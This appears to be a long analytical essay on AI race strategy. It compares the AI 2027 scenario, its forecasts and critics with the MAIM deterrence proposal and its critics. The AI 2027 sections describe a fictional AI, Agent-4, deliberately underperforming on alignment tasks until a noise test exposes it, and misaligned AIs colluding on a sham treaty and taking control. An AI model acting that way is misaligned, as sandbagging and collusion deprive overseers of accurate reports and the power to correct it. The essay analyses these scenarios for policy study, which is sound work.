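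The American lead may be too short to allow the delay he wants. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic has decided to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. If the whole American frontier slowed by six weeks, that would use up between 12 and 23 percent of such a lead. An extra year or two would use up all of it, unless China slowed down as well.

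Slowing American AI development might also slow China's. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, rather than six or seven, if it couldn't follow the United States so closely. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and benefit from leaks. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, their rivals would have six months' fewer models to learn from. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. On this account, a government can't calculate how much of the lead would remain after a slowdown by subtracting the delay from the current lead.

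All these figures measure the lead in models. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should count for so little. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic itself described a "commanding lead" as one in model intelligence, adoption and global distribution. A country could slow the development of its best models and still extend its lead in adoption and distribution.

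Amodei's position on alignment difficulty is more explicit than Aschenbrenner's. He believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, so alignment difficulty counts as "varied". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this belief without argument. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low for superintelligence, and that by competing to build it the company pushes others to do the same.

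## Which variables drive AI 2027 and other scenario forecasts?

Aschenbrenner thought that a country only two months ahead of its rival would probably not pause for safety. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander (AI Futures Project, April 2025), puts a fictional American company, OpenBrain, two months ahead of a Chinese company, DeepCent. OpenBrain's best AI system seems to be sabotaging safety research, and a committee has to decide whether to continue or slow down. The scenario has an ending for each decision. If the committee continues, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. If it slows down, humans stay in control of AI, although at first only a small group of them.

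### How the forecasts fed the story

Five research supplements accompany the story, covering compute, timelines, takeoff, the goals that AI systems might develop, and security. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Lifland described a less orderly process than finishing these forecasts and then writing a story to fit them. Most of the compute forecast came early, and its numbers went straight into the story. For the AI's goals, the team wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, though Lifland recalled giving it only a 10 or 20 percent chance.

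The timelines and takeoff forecasts mostly came after the AI 2027 scenario. Moving superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the plot, so these two supplements mainly explain the authors' reasoning. The takeoff forecast did help them decide how far apart to place the milestones.

The 2027 date began as Kokotajlo's judgment. When the team started writing, it was close to his median estimate for AI that could do essentially all human work. His median had moved later by publication, but the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. In the scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* gives three overall forecasts for this milestone, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033.

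The calculations in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* also assume that neither governments nor companies deliberately slow AI down, so strategists can't use them to estimate how likely an early slowdown is or how much time it would gain.

Lifland also pointed out that a detailed scenario will be too calm if each month is written as the most likely continuation of the last. If some extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one over two years is 52 percent, but a scenario written this way would include none. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

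### What the authors calculated

The most important number in the story is the research multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated the multiplier at four milestones, along with the time that human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next:

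| Milestone | Date in the story | Multiplier | Time to the next milestone without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, with a 15 percent chance of no gap |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

Nineteen years of research would take about nine months at 25 times the normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. The multiplier rises between the two milestones, and the forecast's median dates for them are four months apart.

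Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would speed up the writing of code about a hundredfold but research as a whole only about fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and more compute accounts for the rest, so when OpenBrain's research multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, its overall progress is about five times as fast as it would otherwise be.

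The story presents these estimates more precisely than the forecast does. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story, and their 80 percent interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The forecast leaves out growth in training compute, which may explain part of the difference. But the story shows only a nine-month takeoff, and one that lasts for decades would call for a different strategy.

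AI 2027 also quantifies OpenBrain's lead over China's DeepCent, which shrinks in time but grows in the amount of research it represents. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027. With the early-2026 multiplier of 1.5, a six-month lead would have represented nine months of ordinary research on algorithms. In the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier is between 10 and 25, so a two-month lead represents 20 to 50 months of that research. Kokotajlo distinguished between a lead in time and a lead in ideas in his 2021 review.

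In AI 2027, DeepCent has stolen one of OpenBrain's models by August 2027 but still progresses only half as fast. Compute explains much of this gap. American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute, including OpenBrain's 20 percent, while China has 10 percent.

### What the authors decided

The calculations can help show how much an event would matter if it happened. But AI 2027 had to choose which events happen, and several of those choices affect the strategic situation.

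In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027, while OpenBrain is using the system to speed up its research. The scenario supports this with a technical account of how an insider could help copy the model in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The account makes a theft plausible, but it doesn't determine whether or when one succeeds. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails. If China had failed too, OpenBrain would probably have had more than two months to spend on safety when it needed them.

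The discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned also involves luck. Agent-4 is a later system that does AI research better than any human. Monitors find that adding random noise to copies of it improves their performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests it had been doing them badly on purpose. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project calls it "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught". Without the evidence from the noise test, OpenBrain's safety team couldn't have written the warning memo that was leaked to the *New York Times*, and the committee would have had much less reason to consider slowing down.

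AI 2027 also invents the committee of officials and company leaders that the White House sets up after the leak to oversee OpenBrain. The government could instead have nationalized the company, which the president decided against in February, or left its managers in charge.

AI 2027 also includes public opinion as a variable. The public is hostile to OpenBrain in both endings, but its views affect decisions much more in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. In July 2027, 25 percent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 percent disapprove. In the race ending, most of the public supports negotiating with China, and the Chinese leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because he thinks America is winning. In the slowdown ending, public pressure is one reason the committee votes as it does.

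### The endings compared

Both endings start in October 2027 and share everything before then, including the theft, the two-month lead and a misaligned Agent-4. They then diverge:

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Alignment work | Quick fixes that hide the problem | Dozens of outside experts, then AI that reasons in readable English |
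| Position against China | Three months ahead in November | Level in December, ahead again in February |
| OpenBrain's share of world compute | No increase described | Rises from 20 to 50 percent |
| American AI | Misaligned | Aligned from Safer-2 onward |
| Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Agreement with China | 2029, a sham arranged by two misaligned AIs | 2028, negotiated by one aligned AI and one misaligned AI |
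| Who ends up in control | AI | An oversight committee, and later perhaps Congress and the public |

The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months, and in February 2028 the president chooses to race hard again in the hope of defeating China. Takeoff is very fast in both endings.

OpenBrain's temporary retreat sets it back further than the delay suggests, because it replaces Agent-4, which could speed up AI research 70-fold, with Safer-1, which speeds it up only 20-fold. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead. It recovers because the president has used emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. With five times as much compute as DeepCent, OpenBrain is speeding up AI research 200-fold by February, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent.

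This adds to Aschenbrenner's argument about using a lead to work on safety. A country with a short lead may still be able to pause if it has compute in reserve, because it can use that compute to regain the lead afterward. In AI 2027 the reserve belongs to OpenBrain's competitors, so the pause also depends on whether the president is willing to take their compute and whether they are willing to cooperate.

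### What two endings can show about causes

Humanity's survival depends both on the vote, which two people could reverse by changing their minds, and on what happens afterward. In the slowdown ending, researchers find a training method that works, within about three months, and nobody on the committee carries out a coup in the meantime. The vote makes the research possible but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

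Two variables, the committee's vote and whether a few months of work can solve alignment, allow four combinations. In the race ending, the committee continues without a serious attempt to solve alignment. In the slowdown ending, it slows down and finds a solution. AI 2027 has no ending in which the committee slows down, loses the lead and still has no AI it can trust, or in which it continues and the quick fixes happen to work. Without those cases, a reader can't tell how much of the good outcome comes from the decision and how much from alignment being easy enough.

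When AXRP asked Lifland why AI 2027 has two endings, he said the team had tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't make the necessary geopolitics seem realistic. That suggests a longer slowdown would need cooperation with China much earlier than October 2027, though it only shows what a few informed writers found believable.

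Neither ending is a recommendation. The AI Futures Project prefers slowing down to racing, but rejects many of the choices in both endings. Larsen later helped write a policy proposal. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), he and his co-authors want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that developing superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Like Amodei, they treat takeoff speed as a choice, while *AI 2027* mostly takes it as given.

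Under the four marks, *AI 2027* varies some conditions that the race essays assume:

| Variable | Mark | How the story treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers' response to warnings | varied | The two votes lead to different endings |
| Readability of AI reasoning | varied | Misalignment is easier to catch when AI thinks in English |
| Control of compute | varied | Consolidation lets OpenBrain regain its lead |
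| Verification capacity | varied | A treaty fails while neither side trusts the checks and succeeds once both do |
| Trustworthiness of those in control | varied | The committee may give up its power or keep it |
| Lead | assumed | Two months at the moment of decision |
| Timelines and takeoff speed | assumed | From superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year |
| Alignment difficulty | assumed | Current methods fail, but a few months of careful work succeeds |
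| Security of model weights | assumed | China succeeds in stealing Agent-2 |
| Number of near-peers | assumed | One American company is clearly ahead of the others |
| Offense–defense balance | assumed | Nobody can stop a superintelligent attacker |

The mark for alignment difficulty is the most debatable of these. Both endings of AI 2027 are consistent with the same underlying difficulty, since OpenBrain makes a serious attempt to solve the problem in only one of them. A reader could still call the variable "varied" because American AI is aligned in one ending and misaligned in the other.

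### Critics of the story

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario's emphasis on AI that improves itself but finds only the race ending realistic, saying that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". *AI 2027* largely concedes this, describing the slowdown ending as muddling through with the help of luck and calling its technical assumptions about alignment optimistic. If this criticism is right, the slowdown ending shows that a good outcome is conceivable but gives little reason to expect one from a two-month lead.

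In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that AI 2027 underrates defensive technology. In the scenario's race ending, AI can cover the prairies with factories, yet people remain almost as vulnerable to a biological attack as they are today. Buterin thought that if the strongest AI could transform the landscape by 2030, weaker AI systems could equip buildings with air filters and sensors by then. He also thought this weakened the case for helping one developer get far ahead of everyone else, because a world with several capable defenders might be able to protect itself.

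AI 2027 partly explains why people can't defend themselves. By 2030 no independent AI is left to protect them, because the American and Chinese systems have conspired to replace themselves with a joint successor that serves both AIs. Lifland told AXRP that the bioweapon was only one possible mechanism. He thinks that once everyone relies on misaligned AI to run the world, other routes would lead to the same outcome. Air filters wouldn't help much if the misaligned AI had designed and installed them.

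Buterin's objection is stronger for 2027 and early 2028, before AI runs the economy and the armed forces. If companies and governments used that time to spread defensive technology, a misaligned AI might have a harder time taking over. AI 2027 includes some defense, such as the security measures that produce a stalemate in cyberwarfare between OpenBrain and DeepCent, but no ending shows how a broad defensive effort would fare. The offense–defense balance could change the advice here, because governments have a reason to share capable AI widely if protection can keep up, but sharing may only arm more attackers if it can't.

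### Critics of the timelines

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, criticized the timelines model for relying on growth that gets faster and faster. The model uses the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had found that this length was doubling every four months or so.

The pattern of growth makes a large difference. Suppose AI needs 15 more doublings to become a superhuman coder. If every doubling takes four months, that is five years away. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it is less than 32 months away. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months, because

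> 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40.

When growth accelerates, the starting point matters surprisingly little. If today's AI could complete tasks only half as long, it would need one more doubling. That adds four months with steady growth but less than one with accelerating growth, because the extra doubling comes at the end, when doublings are short. Such a forecast depends heavily on the assumption that growth accelerates, which a few years of data may not be enough to test.

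The team has revised the model several times. In May 2025, Lifland responded to feedback with changes that lengthened his timelines somewhat, and he analyzed how much accelerating growth mattered. Changes in July pushed the median back by another year and a half. The team also corrected a mistake in a graph's original curve. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier models. It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than they did. The main reason the team gives is that it now expects less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

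A later date doesn't refute the story's account of the race, because the same events could happen in 2031. But it could change the strategy, because four more years would give governments time to build verification systems and companies time to secure their model weights, and someone else might be in the lead by then.

### What the authors graded

In February 2026 the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the quantitative predictions at about 65 percent of the pace in the story. The results were uneven:

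- Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, rose from 72 to 74.5 percent by mid-2025. The authors had predicted 85 percent.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, compared with June in the story.
- Compute grew mostly as predicted, although the largest training runs may not have.
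- AI sped up research less than predicted, largely because the authors lowered their estimate of how much it had been helping at the start of 2025.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, so the figure is averaged by category to keep compute from dominating it. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent.

At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, events set in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months to arrive and so happen in December 2027. The end of the takeoff would move from December 2027 to about the middle of 2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the authors estimated that the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

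The grading is unusually open for a forecast of this kind, but the score measures how fast AI is progressing, not whether AI 2027 was right about the strategic situation. The scenario's theft, memo, vote and negotiations all come after 2025, so nobody could grade them yet. Alignment is hard to score at any date because, as a commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed, people can't grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

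One strategic variable, the gap between the top companies, did come up, though it isn't part of the 65 percent. AI 2027 has other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but its authors had come to think the gap was more like zero to two months. Another commenter doubted that any company could be called the leader, because different companies were ahead in different areas.

That difference could matter more than the slower pace. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends a month training a weaker model, and only China threatens to overtake it. If two American companies had been a month behind, they could have overtaken it too, and a committee overseeing only OpenBrain could not have slowed the race. The president would have had to restrain all three companies from the start.

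### Scenarios that begin with the uncertainties

*AI 2027* developed its scenario one period at a time, so its variables emerged from the plot. Other scenario writers choose their variables first. The UK Government Office for Science based its 2023 *AI 2030* scenarios on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It combined different values of these into five scenarios. In one of them, AI falls short of expectations, a possibility that neither ending of *AI 2027* covers.

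Building scenarios from a list of uncertainties makes it easier to see what they leave out. This set's five uncertainties don't include takeoff speed or the size of the lead, which limits its use in deciding whether to race. It also gives much less detail than *AI 2027* on how one event leads to another, such as how the theft of a model might make a government less willing to pause.

This method also doesn't isolate causes. Two scenarios may differ in capability, ownership and safety at once, so a reader can't tell which difference produced the better result. Changing one variable at a time would help, and the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) comes fairly close to doing so. It returns to the world of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. But it also changes what happens after OpenBrain discovers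 that Agent-4 is misaligned, so the number of competitors can't explain every difference in the outcome.

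## What does the 2025 deterrence strategy depend on?

Katzke and Futerman warned that a nuclear-armed country might attack a rival's AI project rather than lose its deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed a strategy that relies on the threat of such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that the great powers can already cripple one another's AI projects, and that if each expects the others to do so, none should dare to use AI in a bid to dominate the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD) in nuclear strategy.

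### Three threats and three lines of effort

Deterrence is only part of the strategy, because the three authors see three different threats:

- **Rival states** could use AI to develop new weapons. Some would let a country subdue its opponents without affecting their nuclear deterrents. Others would cancel those deterrents and give one country a "strategic monopoly" on power.
- **Terrorists and small rogue states** could use AI to make biological weapons or attack power and water systems.
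- **Uncontrolled AI** could result from a society gradually becoming too dependent on AI to switch it off, from someone deliberately releasing a dangerous system, or from an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, that outruns its safeguards.

Deterrence addresses new superweapons and runaway AI self-improvement. Nonproliferation keeps advanced chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from rogue actors, who may not respond to threats. Competitiveness covers domestic chip factories, drone manufacturing, laws for AI agents and measures to keep society stable as AI takes over jobs.

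Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies. They consider a hands-off policy reckless because it would let companies develop and release AI without restrictions, and AI often favors attackers. They argue that a voluntary moratorium would mean armed forces giving up abilities they want, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They also object that a government project to monopolize superintelligence depends on rivals watching it being built without intervening.

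The 2025 deterrence strategy's objection to a moratorium also creates a difficulty for the strategy itself. The strategy holds that a treaty needs the threat of force behind it, but a state can't use force sensibly unless it knows what its rival is doing.

### How the deterrent is supposed to work

MAIM works only if five things happen:

| What has to happen | Variable it depends on |
|---|---|
| A state sees a rival's project and learns what it is for | Observability |
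| It judges that the project has become too dangerous | Red lines, expected lead and loss-of-control risk |
| It is able to disrupt the project | Vulnerability of the project |
| It makes a threat that the rival believes | Credibility, including willingness to risk escalation |
| The rival decides to hold back | The value it places on winning, and how rationally it decides |

Takeoff speed affects all five, because the state has to see, judge and act before the project succeeds.

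On the first condition, Hendrycks and colleagues expect ordinary espionage to reveal a lot. They also argue that the danger gives a state reason to intervene without having to predict whether its rival can control its AI. If the rival loses control, everyone's survival is at risk, and if it keeps control of a powerful enough AI, it can dominate everyone else.

The 2025 strategy treats AI projects as easy to disrupt because leading AI development needs enormous data centers. Moving one underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still interfere during construction. To make threats believable, the strategy calls for states to agree on an escalation ladder of responses, from espionage through covert and overt sabotage to physical attacks and wider hostilities. A government that understands the ladder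 is less likely to mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

The same reasoning applies whichever country is ahead. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, considers a scenario in which China overtakes American laboratories and asks how the United States might reasonably respond.

Under MAIM, a country promises to act before its rival's project is finished, whereas under MAD, the nuclear version of deterrence, it promises to retaliate after an attack. States would also have to stay vulnerable on purpose, much as the superpowers limited missile defenses in their 1972 treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing data centers far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and using inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service.

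The standoff in the 2025 strategy is meant to be temporary, in the hope that economic growth and better relations will eventually allow countries to develop superintelligence together, slowly and under joint supervision.

### Offense–defense balance has a different job

*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a flow chart for deciding whether to let a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses, spread without restrictions. Its logic is:

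1. If the technology helps defenders more than attackers, spread it widely.
2. If it helps attackers more, ask whether the harm could be catastrophic.
3. If the harm would stay local, the decision is debatable.
4. If the harm could grow to a catastrophic scale, limit the technology's spread.

An AI system able to design pathogens falls under the last rule. A virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment, so the attacker has a head start. Software is a mixed case. Developers constantly update popular web browsers, but a power company may run old software for decades because it can't shut down to install a fix.

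The flow chart is for deciding who should have access to AI. Whether deterrence between great powers will work depends on whether AI projects are easier to attack or to protect, and the answer could be different for AI projects than for the public. Vaccines and better software might one day make the public much safer from AI-assisted terrorism while data centers remain easy to damage. Under the flow chart, governments could then let AI spread more freely, and MAIM would still function. If governments instead learned to protect data centers but not the public, MAIM would fail and the case for nonproliferation would remain.

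### Lead, takeoff speed and loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues judge a lead by the size of the capability gap. They argue that states can tolerate a small gap but won't accept a large one, so theft that narrows the gap can make an attack less likely, as Katzke and Futerman also noted. The paper recommends security good enough to stop terrorists and malicious insiders, but describes complete protection against a superpower as implausible and likely to increase tension. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted American laboratories to keep China out.

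The West's lead also depends on Taiwan, which makes its most advanced AI chips. A Chinese invasion could cut off that supply and give China the lead.

Takeoff speed depends mainly on whether countries start a recursion. In the paper's example, developers make 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if bottlenecks reduced the gain to a factor of ten, a decade of progress would take one year. A country that was only slightly ahead could then develop far more capable AI than its rivals.

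*Superintelligence Strategy* treats loss of control as the likely result of a recursion at full speed. It compares the double-digit risks that racing governments might accept with the physicist Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A slow recursion with human inspection might be acceptable because it would give people time to improve the safeguards as the AI changed.

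These are the marks for the paper:

| Variable | Mark | How Hendrycks and colleagues treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | varied | A large capability gap invites sabotage; a small one doesn't |
| Takeoff speed | varied | They would deter a rushed recursion but might later allow a slow one |
| Loss-of-control risk | varied | Loss of control may kill everyone; success may let one state dominate |
| Offense–defense balance | varied | It decides whether a technology should spread |
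| Verification capacity | varied | A treaty is toothless without it, and inspections make sabotage less likely |
| Observability | assumed | Spies can learn enough about a rival's project |
| Vulnerability of AI projects | assumed | States can disable a project before it succeeds |
| Rational governments | assumed | Those with dangerous AI respond to threats |
| Timelines | mentioned | Researchers expect superintelligence, but the strategy needs no date |
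| Political stability | mentioned | It deserves protection, but deterrence works the same way without it |

The mark for political stability is debatable. The paper devotes a section to it, with proposals such as AI forecasts for officials and a share of computing power for every citizen. But it treats stability as a goal for governments, and doesn't discuss whether mass unemployment would change how a government makes or responds to threats.

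Timelines may matter more than the paper suggests. If an underground data center takes several years longer to build, a government can finish one in time if it expects superintelligence in 15 years, but not if it expects it in two.

### How likely is it?

In December 2025, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduced the argument to three premises, with artificial superintelligence shortened to ASI. He made the United States the leader and China the country threatening sabotage, and gave his own probability for each premise:

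- **70 percent:** China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI.
- **60 percent, if China expects that:** China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- **60 percent, if both of those hold:** the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney lists reasons to doubt each premise. Even a superintelligence may struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and many influential people in China doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. China may fear American retaliation or believe it can catch up. The United States may think China is bluffing, or its leaders may not want to look weak. In support of the premises, China would have little reason to trust an American promise that nobody could enforce afterward, and American voters probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world.

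Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that all the premises are true:

> 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 percent.

Delaney says he is treating the premises as largely independent, but he doesn't need that assumption to multiply their probabilities. His second figure is already conditional on China expecting to lose its power, and his third is conditional on China having also acted. Conditional probabilities like these can be multiplied however closely the events are related.

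Independence would matter if he had used the overall chance of Chinese action instead. Suppose China had a 60 percent chance of acting if it feared losing its power and a 5 percent chance if it didn't. With a 70 percent chance of that fear, the overall chance of action would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 43.5 percent. Multiplying that by 70 percent would put the chance that China both fears the loss and acts at about 30 percent, but the correct figure is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent.

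The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down, which is the most dangerous outcome. They also imply a 58 percent chance that China either doesn't fear ASI enough or doesn't take effective action.

However, the 25 percent may leave out the most successful kind of deterrence, in which no attack is needed, because Delaney counts his second premise as true only if Chinese attacks cause a delay. He recognizes that the United States might choose not to race if it expected sabotage, which makes the total chance of restraint higher than 25 percent. The chance of a lasting standoff could still be lower, because either side might later try to build ASI in secret, and he thinks preventing that depends crucially on verification.

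### Would success be a good thing?

To assess whether MAIM is desirable, as opposed to whether it will happen, Delaney compares an American race to ASI with a negotiated slowdown and with a nuclear war that began as sabotage. This comparison requires several more variables: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely MAIM is to cause one, the chance of solving alignment with and without the extra time, and how good a future led by the United States would be compared with one shared with China.

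Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment has a 50 percent chance of success in a race and a 70 percent chance after a long slowdown. Suppose also that someone values a good future led by the United States at 100, one shared with China at 90, and either misaligned AI or nuclear war at zero. Racing then has an expected value of 50, and a peaceful slowdown has 63. MAIM is better than racing if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below about 21 percent.

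If alignment is easier, with an 80 percent chance of success in a race and 85 percent after a slowdown, racing is worth 80 and a slowdown is worth 76.5. MAIM is then worse than racing, even if it carries no risk of war.

The answer affects security policy. People who prefer an American race should want hardened data centers and a credible threat of retaliation. People who prefer MAIM should want data centers that a rival can observe and disrupt. Delaney and his colleagues had found better cybersecurity desirable under almost all of their nine strategic visions, but he says people who prefer MAIM should not pursue the highest level. Research on alignment and verification is useful in either case.

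### Could a rival see enough to act?

Critics from MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) question nearly every step of the argument. Wildeford and Delaney of IAPS point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that everyone can recognize a nuclear strike, but a government might hide an AI project or split it across many sites. Even when a data center is visible, observers can't tell from looking at it how dangerous the AI inside is.

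MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds a circular argument in the proposal. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Even developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities may improve after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states can begin with espionage because security at most AI laboratories is very lax. They say inspections can come later, once rivals see that openness protects their ordinary AI services from attack. They also argue that poor visibility is a danger in any race to ASI, with or without MAIM.

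This reply weakens the charge of circularity, since a state can start with imperfect information, but it doesn't solve the problem of judging capability. Even if spies accurately report how many chips a project uses, their government may still not know whether the next model will be able to automate AI research.

### Where is the red line?

A red line is a point that one state warns another not to cross. Hendrycks has proposed, for example, drawing one at fully automated research by a large fleet of AI systems. MIRI thinks this line leaves almost no margin for error, because recursive self-improvement might be well advanced before anyone could respond.

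A company might also automate its research gradually, letting AI do 50 percent of it, then 60, then 70, without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. The automation that Amodei described in September 2026 makes this problem more urgent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce ASI, which gives rivals time to act. If that proves wrong, states can agree on an earlier red line. They also argue that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

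The example supports their point about vague threats, but it also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American warning from 2018 as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. A threat that deters attacks on power grids could also deter attacks on data centers.

MIRI would put the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier AI, since both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. But a line there would stop advanced AI development much earlier and postpone some of its benefits, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want most development to continue.

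### Would sabotage prevent a war or start one?

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), were among the first to object that the strategy risked escalation, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They called its threats "unilateral and coercive" and feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. If neither side could tell when the danger had arrived, the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

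Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage to be self-defense against a bid for ASI dominance, which they see as the aggressive act. In their view, states would have a motive to attack dangerous AI projects even if nobody had thought of MAIM. An agreed escalation ladder, private discussions and inspections would make those attacks less likely and less confusing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is right that MAIM doesn't create the motive for sabotage, but publicizing and preparing the threat could still increase the danger. A government that had planned only to watch a rival might develop better means of sabotage, and the rival might assume the worst when it discovered them. Whether the escalation ladder calms a crisis depends on both governments interpreting it the same way, which is hard to test beforehand.

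### Could a project survive?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could rebuild damaged facilities, move its work, or spread it across many sites. MIRI expects sabotage to mostly cause delays. In the strategy exercises its author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

Delay may not be much of a deterrent. Rehman and colleagues noted that a country that stops its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it. Suppose success is worth G to a country, finishing the project will cost C, and sabotage will stop it with probability s. Ignoring any other punishment, the country should continue when

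> (1 − s) × G > C.

If success is worth 50 times the project's remaining cost, sabotage deters the country only if it works more than 98 percent of the time. Adding a punishment equal to 20 times the remaining cost, which the country suffers whether or not the project succeeds, lowers that threshold to 58 percent. This is why MIRI expects states to threaten wider attacks, which are more frightening but also more likely to lead to war.

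The calculation also implies that a country's fear of its own AI would help deterrence. If its leaders think they will probably lose control of a superintelligence, building one is worth much less to them, so a less reliable threat could be enough to deter them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hiding or fortifying a project would take time and money that its developers need for research, and would reveal the government's hostile intentions. They also say MAIM can be useful without stopping ASI, because it can slow a determined country and push it toward less dangerous methods. This claim is easier to defend than the original one, that no power would dare attempt a monopoly. But it makes MAIM less of an alternative to racing, since a slower race may still end with one country in control.

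### Takeoff speed and the 2026 alternatives

MAIM depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts a few days, the leader may finish before its rivals understand what is happening. If it lasts decades, rivals can keep up and have little reason to attack. Delaney thinks a takeoff of months to years is most likely to give China both the motive and the time to act.

Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND authors, bases his alternative on a relatively slow takeoff. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published in early 2026, he argued that superintelligence would emerge through many small steps and arrive in some fields long before others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still need time to make new weapons, so no single moment would allow one country to dominate the world. He also reported that Chinese experts did not generally think a moment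 of profound disadvantage was approaching, which gives reason to doubt Delaney's 70 percent figure.

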